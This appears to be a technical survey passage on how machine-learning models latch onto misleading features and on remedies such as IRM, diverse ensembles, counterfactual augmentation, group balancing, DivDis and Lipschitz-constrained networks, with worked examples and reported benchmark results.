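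If nobody can mark the misleading feature, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of models. They train the first one normally and mark the parts of each input where its gradients are largest. They then penalise the second model for relying on those parts, and continue in the same way. On the tiny images, the second model found the other rule, and the third did no better than guessing because no rule was left. On the digits with grey squares, the second model already matched the accuracy for ordinary digits, but by the last round some models had begun to use the squares again. A person still has to decide which model uses the right features.

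### Training several models that must differ

Teney and colleagues train all the models at the same time and penalise each pair for having similar input gradients. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of two models at the same training input, the penalty is

cos²(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂)² / (|g₁|² |g₂|²).

The penalty is 1 if the gradients are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. A model that follows only shape has the gradient (1, 0) and one that follows only colour has (0, 1), so this pair has no penalty.

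Two models can also meet this requirement while using the same misleading feature. For example, a third input, x3, might be a pixel that is always black in real photographs. The gradients (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, −1) are at right angles, but because x3 is always 0, models with these gradients both rely only on colour in real photographs. Teney and colleagues therefore use unlabelled images to estimate which directions of change occur in natural data. They then penalise the part of each gradient that lies outside those directions, which in this example is the third component.

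The method was tested on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. All four pictures predicted the label in training, but only one did in each of four test sets. An ordinary network scored 99.8% when the handwritten digit was informative and about 50%, the level of chance, for the other three. When eight models were trained with both penalties, the best model for each test set averaged 76.2% across the four sets, and 84.8% after further training on masked images. Training directly on data like the test data gave 85.5%. Without the restriction to natural directions, eight models averaged only 63.0% and 1,024 models only 71.9%, because each model relied on one or a few isolated pixels.

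Teney and colleagues also applied the method to Camelyon17, a dataset in which a model must recognise tumours in tissue slides from hospitals it has not seen. They kept the features of an existing network fixed and trained 12 classifiers on them. The best classifier, after fine-tuning and combining models, reached 82.5% on the test hospitals, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training on the same features. Noisy Student, a method that also learns from unlabelled images, reached 86.7% in the same comparison.

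Teney and colleagues got the 82.5% by using labels from the test hospitals to pick the best model. The model that did best on one set of new hospitals was typically not the best on another, and accuracy on the training hospitals did not show which model would do best on either. Labels for about 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, would have been enough to rank the models almost perfectly. But a developer who has those labelled images could add them to the training set instead.

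The features also had to stay fixed. If the penalty can change the features too, the network can store two copies of colour, and two classifiers that each use a different copy have gradients at right angles.

### Looking for what stays the same

A developer can avoid having to mark the misleading feature by collecting data in several environments, such as different hospitals or countries, and looking for relationships that hold in all of them. In an example from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), cows look the same in two countries, but their link with grass varies because they are photographed on grass 80% of the time in one country and 90% in the other.

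Their method, known as IRM, splits a model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w on top of it. With R_e for the average loss in environment e, IRM solves

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), where w must be an optimal classifier for Φ in every environment.

This is hard to compute, so in practice they fix w at 1, let Φ produce the prediction itself, and minimise

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ( dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1 )² ].

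The derivative shows whether multiplying all the predictions by a slightly different number would lower the loss in that environment.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested IRM on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The label was 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9, with 25% of the labels flipped at random. Colour matched the resulting label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% in the test. With labels, digit groups and colours coded as −1 or 1 and squared-error loss, the best multiplier for colour is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. IRM therefore penalises a model that uses the compromise, 0.7, in both environments. The best multiplier for the digit group is 0.5 in both, so a model that uses only the digit group, with that multiplier, incurs no penalty.

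| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

Removing the colour worked better than IRM, but it required knowing that colour was the problem. IRM requires knowing which environment each training example came from, and it also needs the misleading relationship to vary between environments while the useful one stays the same. If colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both environments, IRM's penalty would not have discouraged the model from using colour.

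### How a misleading feature can pass the test

Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a model could satisfy their criterion without being invariant. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) showed that it can, even with unlimited data from each environment. In their linear setting, IRM finds the right model only if there are more environments than misleading features. Otherwise, IRM's solution relies on misleading features, and some model that uses only those features has a lower training loss than the right one.

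The coloured digits can show why if each image also has a tinted border. Suppose the border matches the label 90% of the time in the first environment and 80% in the second, while the main colour, independently of the border, matches it 80% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. A model that counts how many of these two hints point to each answer, and guesses when they disagree, is right 85% of the time in both environments. Both hints are right in 72% of images, and they disagree in 26%, half of which the model guesses correctly. The count has exactly the same relationship with the label in each environment, so it passes the test of invariance. It is also more accurate than the digit, which matches the label 75% of the time. A third environment with different percentages could show that the count's relationship with the label is not invariant.

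For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that more training environments may not be enough. A model can nearly minimise IRM's penalised loss and behave almost exactly like the right one on the training data, but still rely on the misleading features in environments that differ enough from those in training. If the misleading relationship is reversed there, the model's accuracy is close to zero. To rule out such models, the training environments must roughly cover the conditions in which the model will be used, and that coverage would also help ordinary training.

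### Tests against ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who proposed IRM, compared it with ordinary training and seven other specialised methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Their benchmark, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each with several environments. For every method, they hid one environment at a time, tried 20 random combinations of settings, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

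With settings chosen by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the hidden environments, IRM averaged 66.0%, and CORAL, the best method, averaged 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point under any of three ways of choosing settings.

The choice of settings mattered most for the coloured digits. IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0% when the settings were chosen using data from the training environments, but 70.2% and 58.5% when they were chosen using data from the hidden environment. IRM can therefore produce a model that relies less on colour, but a developer without examples from the new environment may be unable to identify it.

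DomainBed is only a partial test of whether IRM removes a misleading feature. In most of its datasets, the environments differ in the style or source of the images, which is only weakly related to the label. "Ordinary training" also included augmentation (random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to grey) on all the datasets except the digits, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features. The benchmark therefore shows that the specialised methods added little to a network already trained with generic augmentation.

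Recent results mostly agree. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, a 2026 benchmark study, attributes the gains reported before DomainBed largely to inconsistent evaluation. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) collects several findings that ordinary training on pooled data is hard to beat. In one of them, from 2025, a more carefully tuned version called ERM++ outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), the average results of IRM and ordinary training differed by at most 0.4 points on each of three datasets, though the test kept the image features fixed, which limits what any method can change. The paper reports that its own method gained 2.1 to 4.2 points over the baselines, but this needs an independent test.

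Some newer methods show small gains. On four DomainBed datasets, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports an average of 59.8% for ordinary training, 52.2% for IRM and 61.9% for SAGM, a later method, all with the same type of network. Ordinary training also reached 61.9% with a different network, a small vision transformer.

### Erasing a feature from the representation

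Another approach lets the network process the whole input and then removes information about the misleading feature from its internal representation, the list of numbers that it computes before its final answer. *BiasFlow* (2026) does this with a penalty during training. For each class c, let μ(c, 1) be the average representation of examples with the misleading attribute and μ(c, 0) the average of those without it. With C classes and d numbers in the representation, the penalty is

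(1/C) Σ_c |μ(c, 1) − μ(c, 0)|² / d.

The developer needs labels for both the attribute and the class. The constraint compares averages within each class because the attribute and the class usually go together, so aligning all red examples with all blue ones would also remove much of the information about shape. This comparison requires examples of every combination of attribute and class. If the data contain only blue circles and red squares, there is no average for blue squares to compare with the one for red squares. Like the training pairs, this constraint depends on the kind of examples that augmentation would add.

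Equal averages do not remove all information about the attribute. Suppose one number in the representation, z, is always 0 for blue squares and equally often −2 or 2 for red squares. The average is 0 for both. A linear classifier trained in the usual way cannot use z to reduce its loss, because z only adds variation around each group's average score. As with predictions over an orbit, such variation cannot lower a convex loss. But z² is 0 for blue and 4 for red, so a later layer that can compute squares, or a similar function, can recover the colour perfectly. *BiasFlow* therefore does not claim that its penalty prevents every classifier from recovering the attribute.

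Where the erasure takes place therefore matters. It protects best just before a final linear layer, since nothing after that point can compute z². If a developer erases the feature once and then resumes ordinary training of the earlier layers, the network can learn to encode it again, because the feature still lowers the training loss. There is also a practical trap. To save computation, a program may compare stored averages from earlier batches. *BiasFlow* notes that a term made of two stored averages still appears in the reported loss but does nothing to change the network. (Developers also remove concepts from language models during fine-tuning, where the aim is to control much broader behaviour.)

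### Does a smaller model help?

A large network can memorise the exceptions to a misleading rule, so a smaller one might have to learn the right rule instead. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found some support for this, but only when they also reweighted the training data. They used photographs of faces, in which hair colour correlated with gender, and of birds, in which species correlated with background. They divided each dataset into four groups, such as waterbirds on land, and gave every group equal total weight in training.

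| Dataset | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, large models |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 25.6% | above 60% |
| Birds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The large models fitted every training example and had lower average error than the small models. But without the equal weighting, the error in the worst group was high at every size. Using a small model is not enough by itself, because the misleading rule can be as simple as the right one. In the example with shapes and colours, restricting the class to linear thresholds excluded none of the four rules that fit the data.

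Sagawa and colleagues attribute the harm from larger models to the number of examples a model has to memorise. Suppose the background matches the species in 900 of 1,000 images, while the bird's visible features suggest the wrong species in 150. A small model that uses the background gets the 100 images where the background doesn't match wrong, and the extra weight on rare groups makes these errors count heavily in training. A large model can reach zero training error with either feature by memorising the exceptions. It tends to use the background because that leaves 100 exceptions to memorise instead of 150. In simulations, increasing model size raised the worst group's error only when the majority was large enough and the misleading feature was informative enough relative to the right one. With equally large groups, large models did better than small ones, which is one reason to balance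 the groups in the training data.

Penalising large weights is another way to limit a model, and its effect also depends on the setting. Sagawa and colleagues found that a stronger penalty lowered the worst group's error in large models trained with equal group weights. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses a linear setting where, over some range of penalties, a stronger penalty increases reliance on the misleading feature. Given enough data, the penalty with the best in-distribution loss falls in that range.

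Penalizing large weights can make a model use a misleading feature it would otherwise ignore. Suppose the target equals x1, and a misleading feature x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1. Both features have variance 1. With unlimited data and no penalty, least squares gives the weights (1, 0). Adding 0.5 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss changes them to about (0.53, 0.25). Two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight, so the model uses x2 as a partial substitute for x1.

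General penalties also have trouble removing only the unwanted feature. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) tested L1 and L2, two standard penalties on weights, and EYE, which uses experts' knowledge of the relevant features. All three often suppressed useful features along with misleading ones. *Elastic Representation* (2025) found that combining L1 and L2 penalties on a network's representation preserved more of the useful features than L1 alone, but also more of the misleading ones.

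## Do added counterexamples stop a model from using a misleading feature?

A developer who has examples in which a misleading feature predicts the wrong answer can train the model on them. In experiments on language, images and game-playing agents, this has usually stopped the mistakes that the added examples illustrate, but it has prevented related mistakes less reliably. Examples that vary only one thing can also teach the model a new shortcut. A few hundred examples are sometimes enough, probably because the model already represents the right feature and only has to start using it.

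### Word overlap in language inference

In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models answered "implied" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. This shortcut fails on simple cases, such as the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor".

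The standard training set, MNLI, contains 392,702 sentence pairs, and the shortcut doesn't apply to most of them. The shortcut gives the right answer for 2,158 pairs and the wrong one for 261. Those 261 counterexamples are weaker than they look, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model can get these 133 right by keeping the first shortcut and adding a second one for negation.

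McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test called HANS to find out what models had learned. It contains 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 30 templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the rest. The templates also cover two narrower versions of the shortcut, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit of it.

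BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On the HANS pairs where the shortcut fails, guessing would give 50%, but BERT scored 16% for general word overlap, 4% for unbroken stretches and 16% for grammatical units. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS, so the questions were answerable.

One of the other models, SPINN, had a stronger inductive bias because it received the grammatical structure of each sentence and combined the words accordingly. This helped only a little. SPINN scored 2%, 6% and 11% on the same three groups, while two models without this structure scored between 1% and 3%.

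Added examples had a much larger effect. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen generated 30,000 new pairs from the same templates, about 8% of the size of MNLI, and retrained the models on MNLI and these pairs together. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy did not fall. The exception was a model that ignores word order, which reached only 26% on the pairs that test general word overlap. Its MNLI accuracy also dropped from 72.4% to 66.0%. This model treats a sentence and its reversal as identical, so its model class does not include the function needed to classify the added examples correctly.

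### Sentence types that the added data left out

A model could get a perfect score on familiar templates by memorising them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen therefore repeated the training five times, each time leaving six of the thirty types out of the added data and testing the model on those six.

The augmentation improved BERT's accuracy on some of the withheld types. BERT got more than half of the pairs right on eight of the 15 types where the shortcut fails, up from none before the augmentation. But its accuracy fell from at least 98% to below 50% on five of the 15 types where the shortcut works. The table shows three contrasting pairs of types.

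| Premise | Hypothesis | Implied? | BERT before | BERT after, type withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably the artists saw the authors | The artists saw the authors | No | 8% | 84% |
| Certainly the lawyers resigned | The lawyers resigned | Yes | 100% | 96% |
| Unless the senators ran, … | The senators ran | No | 50% | 100% |
| Because the banker ran, … | The banker ran | Yes | 100% | 3% |
| The senators were helped by the managers | The senators helped the managers | No | 0% | 0% |
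| The authors were supported by the tourists | The tourists supported the authors | Yes | 100% | 0% |

BERT seems to have learned to use the meaning of the adverbs, since it did well on both types without having seen either in the added data. Its perfect score for "unless" is less impressive, because it also rejected nearly every pair with "because". It was probably rejecting this sentence pattern whatever the conjunction.

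The added examples weakened one misleading feature but created another, as the results on passive sentences show most clearly. In each experiment, the added data contained only one of the two passive types, so every added passive had the same label. BERT also gave that label to the withheld type and got every example wrong.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen also tested the retrained BERT on an existing dataset of comparisons, which HANS does not cover, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. Where word overlap is misleading, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on short sentences but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. They suggest that this is because most HANS sentences are short.

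### A hundred runs of the same model

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. Accuracy on held-out MNLI pairs stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but on HANS pairs that swap subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%. The first HANS study had reported 0% for these pairs, the bottom of that range.

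*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the successful and unsuccessful runs lie in separate basins of the loss, so they are more than slight variations of one solution. A basin is a region of weight settings that all fit the training data well, and moving from one basin to another means passing through settings that fit worse. MNLI accuracy does almost nothing to favor one basin over the other.

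McCoy, Min and Linzen propose reducing this variability by using models with stronger inductive biases or training sets that represent more linguistic phenomena. Changing the training set is easier to try with an existing pretrained model.

### How few examples were enough?

In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) added far fewer examples and drew them from MNLI instead of from the HANS templates. Their best method takes a sentence such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" and swaps its subject and object. The original sentence is the premise, the swapped version is the hypothesis, and the label is "not implied".

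| Added examples | Held-out MNLI | Subject and object swapped | Other overlap pairs, not implied | Overlap pairs, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 19% | 30% | 96% |
| 101 | 84% | 53% | 44% | 93% |
| 405 | 84% | 100% | 64% | 77% |
| 1,215 | 84% | 100% | 66% | 77% |

The 405 examples made up about 0.1% of the training set, but they completely fixed the model's errors on swapped sentences. Adding examples also improved accuracy on constructions that the examples did not contain. With 1,215 examples, accuracy on misleading pairs with relative clauses rose from 33% to 83%. Adding randomly shuffled sentences with random labels made no significant difference, so the benefit came from the grammar of the examples.

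Some of the improvement came from the model answering "not implied" more often, since accuracy on the implied pairs fell. But this can't explain all of it, because accuracy averaged over implied and non-implied overlap pairs rose from 62% to 75% with the largest set. A model that only changed how often it gave each answer would have gained on one kind of pair and lost about as much on the other.

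Min and colleagues conclude that BERT had learned a good deal of grammar in pretraining, but that training on MNLI did little to make it use that grammar. That would explain why a few examples of one construction helped with others. Passives were an exception, since even the largest set of added examples raised accuracy on misleading passives only from 1% to 13%. BERT may not have learned the grammar of passives in pretraining, in which case adding a few examples would not be enough.

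The model also mostly kept using the narrower shortcuts. Accuracy rose from 5% to 23% on cases with misleading unbroken stretches and from 13% to 18% on those with misleading grammatical units. Over the whole of HANS, the 405 examples raised accuracy only from 57% to 63%. A method that instead gave more weight to difficult examples already in MNLI reached 74%, although Min and colleagues caution that such results are not directly comparable with theirs, because their own method left the training procedure unchanged.

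### People rewriting the examples

HANS and its successors began with a suspected shortcut. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tried to produce counterexamples without naming the shortcut first. They asked crowd workers to make positive film reviews negative, and negative ones positive, without unnecessary changes. Any text the workers left unchanged would then appear equally often with both labels.

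A simple classifier that weighs individual words, trained on 1,707 original reviews, scored 80.0% on other original reviews but only 51.0% on rewritten ones. It had learned to treat "romantic" as a sign of a good review and "horror" as a sign of a bad one. The workers who rewrote the reviews had no reason to change these words, so combining the original and rewritten reviews broke the association. After training on both versions, the classifier scored 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on rewritten reviews. Training on the same number of reviews, all unedited, gave 85.1% and 54.3%.

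The rewritten test reviews came from the same editing process as the training data, so they are a weaker test than reviews and posts from Amazon, Yelp and Twitter. Kaushik and colleagues compared five types of model on these three sources. Training on the edited data gave higher accuracy than training on the same amount of unedited data in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On Amazon reviews, BERT's accuracy was 85.1% with the edited data and 80.0% with the unedited data.

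The same approach worked less well for language inference. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) used the inference pairs that Kaushik and colleagues had collected. They trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on 8,300 original and edited pairs, and compared it with a model trained on 8,300 unedited pairs from the same source. The edited data gave no advantage on MNLI, which neither model had trained on. Adding the 6,600 edited pairs did improve on training with the 1,700 original pairs alone, but adding 6,600 unedited pairs would have helped too.

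On one stress test, the model trained on edited data did worse than both the model trained on unedited data and the one trained on the 1,700 originals. The test adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, which introduces negation words without changing the right answer. Huang, Liu and Bowman speculate that the edited data may have strengthened an association between negation words and contradiction already present in the original pairs.

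Editing also produces less varied text, because most of each sentence stays the same. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited set of the same size. If editing an example takes a worker about as long as writing a new one, as earlier research suggests, the developer might as well collect new examples for this task.

### What the edits leave unchanged

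Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, suggest that these results are mixed because a model trained on the edited examples learns to use the features that workers changed and to ignore all others, including ones that matter.

Suppose each review has three features. The first two are its remarks on the plot and on the acting, each scored 1 if favourable, −1 if unfavourable and 0 if absent. The third is its genre, scored 1 for romance, −1 for horror and 0 for anything else. In the original data, all three features equal the label, which is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The linear model that fits these labels with the smallest sum of squared weights gives each feature a weight of 1/3.

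Now a worker turns a positive review of a romance into a negative one by making the remarks on the plot harsh, but leaves the praise for the acting. The new example is (−1, 1, 1) with the label −1. The weights must satisfy

w_plot + w_acting + w_genre = 1,
−w_plot + w_acting + w_genre = −1,

so w_plot = 1 and the other two sum to zero. The smallest such weights are (1, 0, 0). If the worker had reversed the remarks on both plot and acting, the second equation would be −w_plot − w_acting + w_genre = −1, and the smallest weights would be (1/2, 1/2, 0).

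| Training data | Weights (plot, acting, genre) | Score: horror film, plot praised | Score: comedy, acting praised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 1/3 |
| With the plot edited | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| With plot and acting edited | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The reviews in the last two columns are both positive, so their scores should be above zero. Training on edits to the plot alone corrects the first score, but the model can no longer classify the second review, which the original model got right. The edits don't distinguish acting from genre, since neither changed when the label did. Joshi and He prove that in a linear model of this kind, incomplete edits can lead to a larger error than no edits if the edited features carry too little of the signal, even when the edited examples are labelled correctly.

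They tested the idea by sorting real edits into types, such as inserting words, replacing words and adding a negation. In language inference, a model trained on insertions scored 79% on other insertions. On two other types of edit, it did worse than a model trained on the same amount of unedited data, scoring 55% against 69% on negations and 68% against 75% on replaced words.

On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, however, training on replaced words also improved accuracy on every other type of edit. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edited, compared with half in the inference experiment, so the unedited questions may have kept the model using the other features. When Joshi and He included more types of edit in the inference training set without changing its size, accuracy on MNLI rose. The variety of edits therefore seems to matter as well as their number.

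### Letting a model write the edits

Language models can produce edits much more cheaply than crowd workers. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a model rewrite film reviews, staying close to the original but changing more than the minimum needed to reverse the sentiment. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new sources, and in some settings worked better than training on human edits.

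The work then shifts to checking the labels. A generated review may still be positive when the developer asked for a negative one, and an example with the wrong label supports the function it was meant to rule out. Developers often ask another language model to judge whether the label has changed. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) compared such judges and found that models unrelated to the one that wrote the edits were the most reliable. Even the best judges differed considerably from human readers, and the paper concludes that a fully automatic process may be inadequate.

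Some wrong labels are tolerable. Min and colleagues labelled all their swapped sentences "not implied", even though some probably were implied. For example, if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer. This labelling did not lower accuracy on MNLI, but they added at most 1,215 examples to a very large dataset. Such errors would matter more if generated edits made up half of the training data.

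### Balancing the groups

Sometimes the training data already contain counterexamples, but too few to outweigh the majority. In the bird photographs that Sagawa and colleagues used, 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. They reweighted the four combinations of bird and background, but a developer can instead discard images until all four are equally common. This keeps only 4 × 56 = 224 images, in which the background no longer predicts the bird.

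Balancing discards 95% of the data here, but *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi et al., 2022) found that this kind of balancing performed about as well as more elaborate methods on standard benchmarks. These networks start from pretrained weights, so they do not have to learn to recognize birds from 224 images. Discarding data is riskier when the network still has much to learn about the task.

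Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2023) avoid most of this waste in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They first train a network on all the data as usual. They then retrain only the last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the network's features, on a small balanced set of images and keep the other layers unchanged. For the birds, a few hundred balanced images were enough to compete with the best specialised methods.

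The method combines the two remedies. The balanced images are counterexamples, and freezing the earlier layers restricts the model class to weighted sums of the existing features. If the network has 2,000 features, the second stage only has to learn about 2,000 weights for each class instead of many millions. A small model class needs few examples, as in the calculation with ten single-feature functions, where one well-chosen label could be enough.

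It also shows that a network can rely on the background even when it represents the bird, much as BERT seems to have represented grammar without using it for inference. Retraining the last layer can't supply the right feature if the earlier layers haven't learned it.

Both methods require the developer to know which feature is misleading and to label it in at least some of the images. Like the penalty in *BiasFlow*, they also need examples of every combination.

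### An agent that runs past the coin

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of labelled answers. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin, which is normally at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and running to the right earn the same reward in training. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved the coin to random places after training. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

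Langosco and colleagues also varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. Even a small percentage of such levels made the agents much less likely to ignore the coin. Each of these levels is a counterexample because running to the right does not reliably earn the reward there.

If the informative levels are very rare, average reward gives an agent little incentive to learn from them. Suppose the coin is out of the way in one level in 1,000. An agent that always runs to the right gets the reward in the other 999, for an average of 0.999 out of a possible 1. A developer can instead select levels by regret, the difference between the best attainable reward and the agent's own. The agent's regret is 0 in the ordinary levels and 1 in the rare one, so a procedure that selects for high regret will show it the rare level repeatedly.

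*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent that approximately maximises average reward can still pursue the wrong goal, but that, under the paper's assumptions, one that approximately minimises its worst-case regret cannot. In experiments with small grid worlds, methods that choose levels by estimated regret were more robust than training on randomly drawn levels, though they did not always find the ideal policy. These methods have to estimate regret because the best attainable reward is usually unknown. The set of possible levels must also include some where the intended and wrong goals call for different behaviour, or the methods will have no counterexamples to select.

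### Finding the examples to add

X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show a thin tube that doctors inserted to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the tube, and will then miss untreated patients. The most useful X-rays to label are those where a tube detector and a collapsed-lung detector disagree, but the developer may not know that either detector exists.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose a method called DivDis that searches for such examples in two stages. It requires labelled training data and a set of unlabelled inputs from the conditions in which the model will be used. In the first stage, a single network learns several output layers, or heads, each of which is a separate classifier on top of shared features. For heads f_1, …, f_N, the loss is

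Σ_i E(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ_i R(f_i).

E is the ordinary error on the labelled data, so every head must fit that data. I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which measures how much can be inferred about one head's prediction from the other's. R penalises a head for giving nearly all the unlabelled inputs the same label.

Simply rewarding disagreement would not work as well. On the unlabelled data, a head could give the opposite of another head's answer every time while using exactly the same feature. Mutual information is high in that case, because each answer reveals the other. With equal numbers of blue circles, red squares, blue squares and red circles as unlabelled data, the shape rule and the colour rule agree on half of the inputs. Knowing one answer tells you nothing about the other, so their mutual information is zero. (The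 method of Teney and colleagues also trains models to differ, but it compares their gradients instead of their predictions on new data.)

In the second stage, DivDis ranks the unlabelled inputs by how strongly the heads disagree on them, and a person labels the top few. DivDis then keeps the head that gets the most right. In the example with shapes, labelling one blue square would be enough to choose between the shape rule and the colour rule. Labelling inputs at random also works, but it uses up labels on inputs where all the heads agree.

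This can save a lot of labelling. In tests where the misleading feature matched the label in every training example, DivDis given four labels from the new conditions did better than two fine-tuning methods given 128. DivDis used its labels only to choose among a few trained models, while the fine-tuning methods used theirs to change a whole model. On the bird photographs, without background labels, DivDis improved accuracy in the worst group by more than 15% over earlier methods.

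The labels can only select a head, so this method works only if one of the heads is already right. If the true rule were shape AND colour, and one head had learned shape and the other colour, either head would be wrong on one of the two missing inputs. A developer could add the newly labelled examples to the training set and repeat the process, but this would require more labels.

Lee and colleagues also note that the heads will not differ usefully when only one function achieves a low training error. DivDis therefore suits underspecified data but not the structural case, in which the misleading feature predicts the training labels better than the right one does. In that case, a head that used the right feature would have a higher training loss, so the first stage would tend to eliminate it before anyone labelled a new example.

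## Which works better when small changes to an input must not change the answer?

A photograph of a cat still shows a cat if someone makes every pixel slightly lighter or darker. But many image classifiers give a different answer after changes too small for a person to see. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. The goal is a stable classifier, which gives the same answer for every image within some small distance of the original.

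A developer can limit how fast the network's output changes as its input changes, or train the network on altered images with their original labels. Limiting the rate of change makes it possible to prove that an answer is stable, while training on altered images has produced networks that get more images right when researchers attack them. For small photographs, the strongest proofs come from constrained networks that also train on artificially generated images.

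### What ordinary images leave open

A training set specifies the right answer only at individual points, so the network's answer can still change between them. Test accuracy is a poor measure of this problem, because the small input changes that alter an answer rarely occur by chance and ordinary test photographs contain almost none. For example, Le and Cao's ten digit classifiers had nearly the same accuracy but very different shares of provably stable answers.

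Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, show how abruptly a network's scores can change. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, an ordinary network scored the right class 10.2 points above the next-highest class, but that lead vanished within an L2 distance of about 0.07. L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared changes to all the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, so a change of that size, spread evenly, would move each value by about a third of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

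Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct a problem in which a stable rule and an unstable rule are both perfectly accurate. Each input has several large features, equal to −1 or 1, and one tiny feature whose sign always matches the label. The large features also determine the label, but only through an arbitrary lookup table. A classifier can use the tiny feature's sign, which a very small change can reverse, or it can learn the table, whose output small changes don't affect.

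With 16 large features, the table has 65,536 entries, and 1,000 training examples cover at most 1.5% of them. A learner that cannot rely on the tiny feature has to guess the rest, so its average accuracy under small changes is below 51%. A constraint can stop the learner from using the tiny feature, and so can added examples in which that feature is zero. But the learner still needs more labelled data to fill in the missing entries, because neither method supplies them.

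Real images have a milder version of this problem. Prach and Lampert found that a classifier can do well on CIFAR-10 using only the directions in which the images barely vary. Ordinary training can therefore benefit from features that a stable classifier must ignore, so an unstable function may fit the data better than a stable one.

### Limiting how fast the output can change

A function F is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

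|F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ L · |x′ − x|.

Suppose F gives each class a score, the highest score wins, and the winner leads the runner-up by m. Let the input change by a distance r, and let a and b be the resulting changes in the winner's score and a rival's score. The winner's lead over that rival falls by b − a, and

b − a ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²) ≤ √2 · L · r.

The first step holds because the cheapest way to close a gap is for the two scores to move towards each other by equal amounts. The second step is the Lipschitz condition. No rival can overtake the winner as long as √2 · L · r is less than m, so the answer cannot change for any

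r < m / (√2 · L).

This distance is the certificate. With a lead of m = 1, it is 1/√2, or about 0.707, when L = 1 and about 0.0707 when L = 10. A large lead alone does not ensure a large certificate, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the lead and L by ten and leaves the certificate unchanged.

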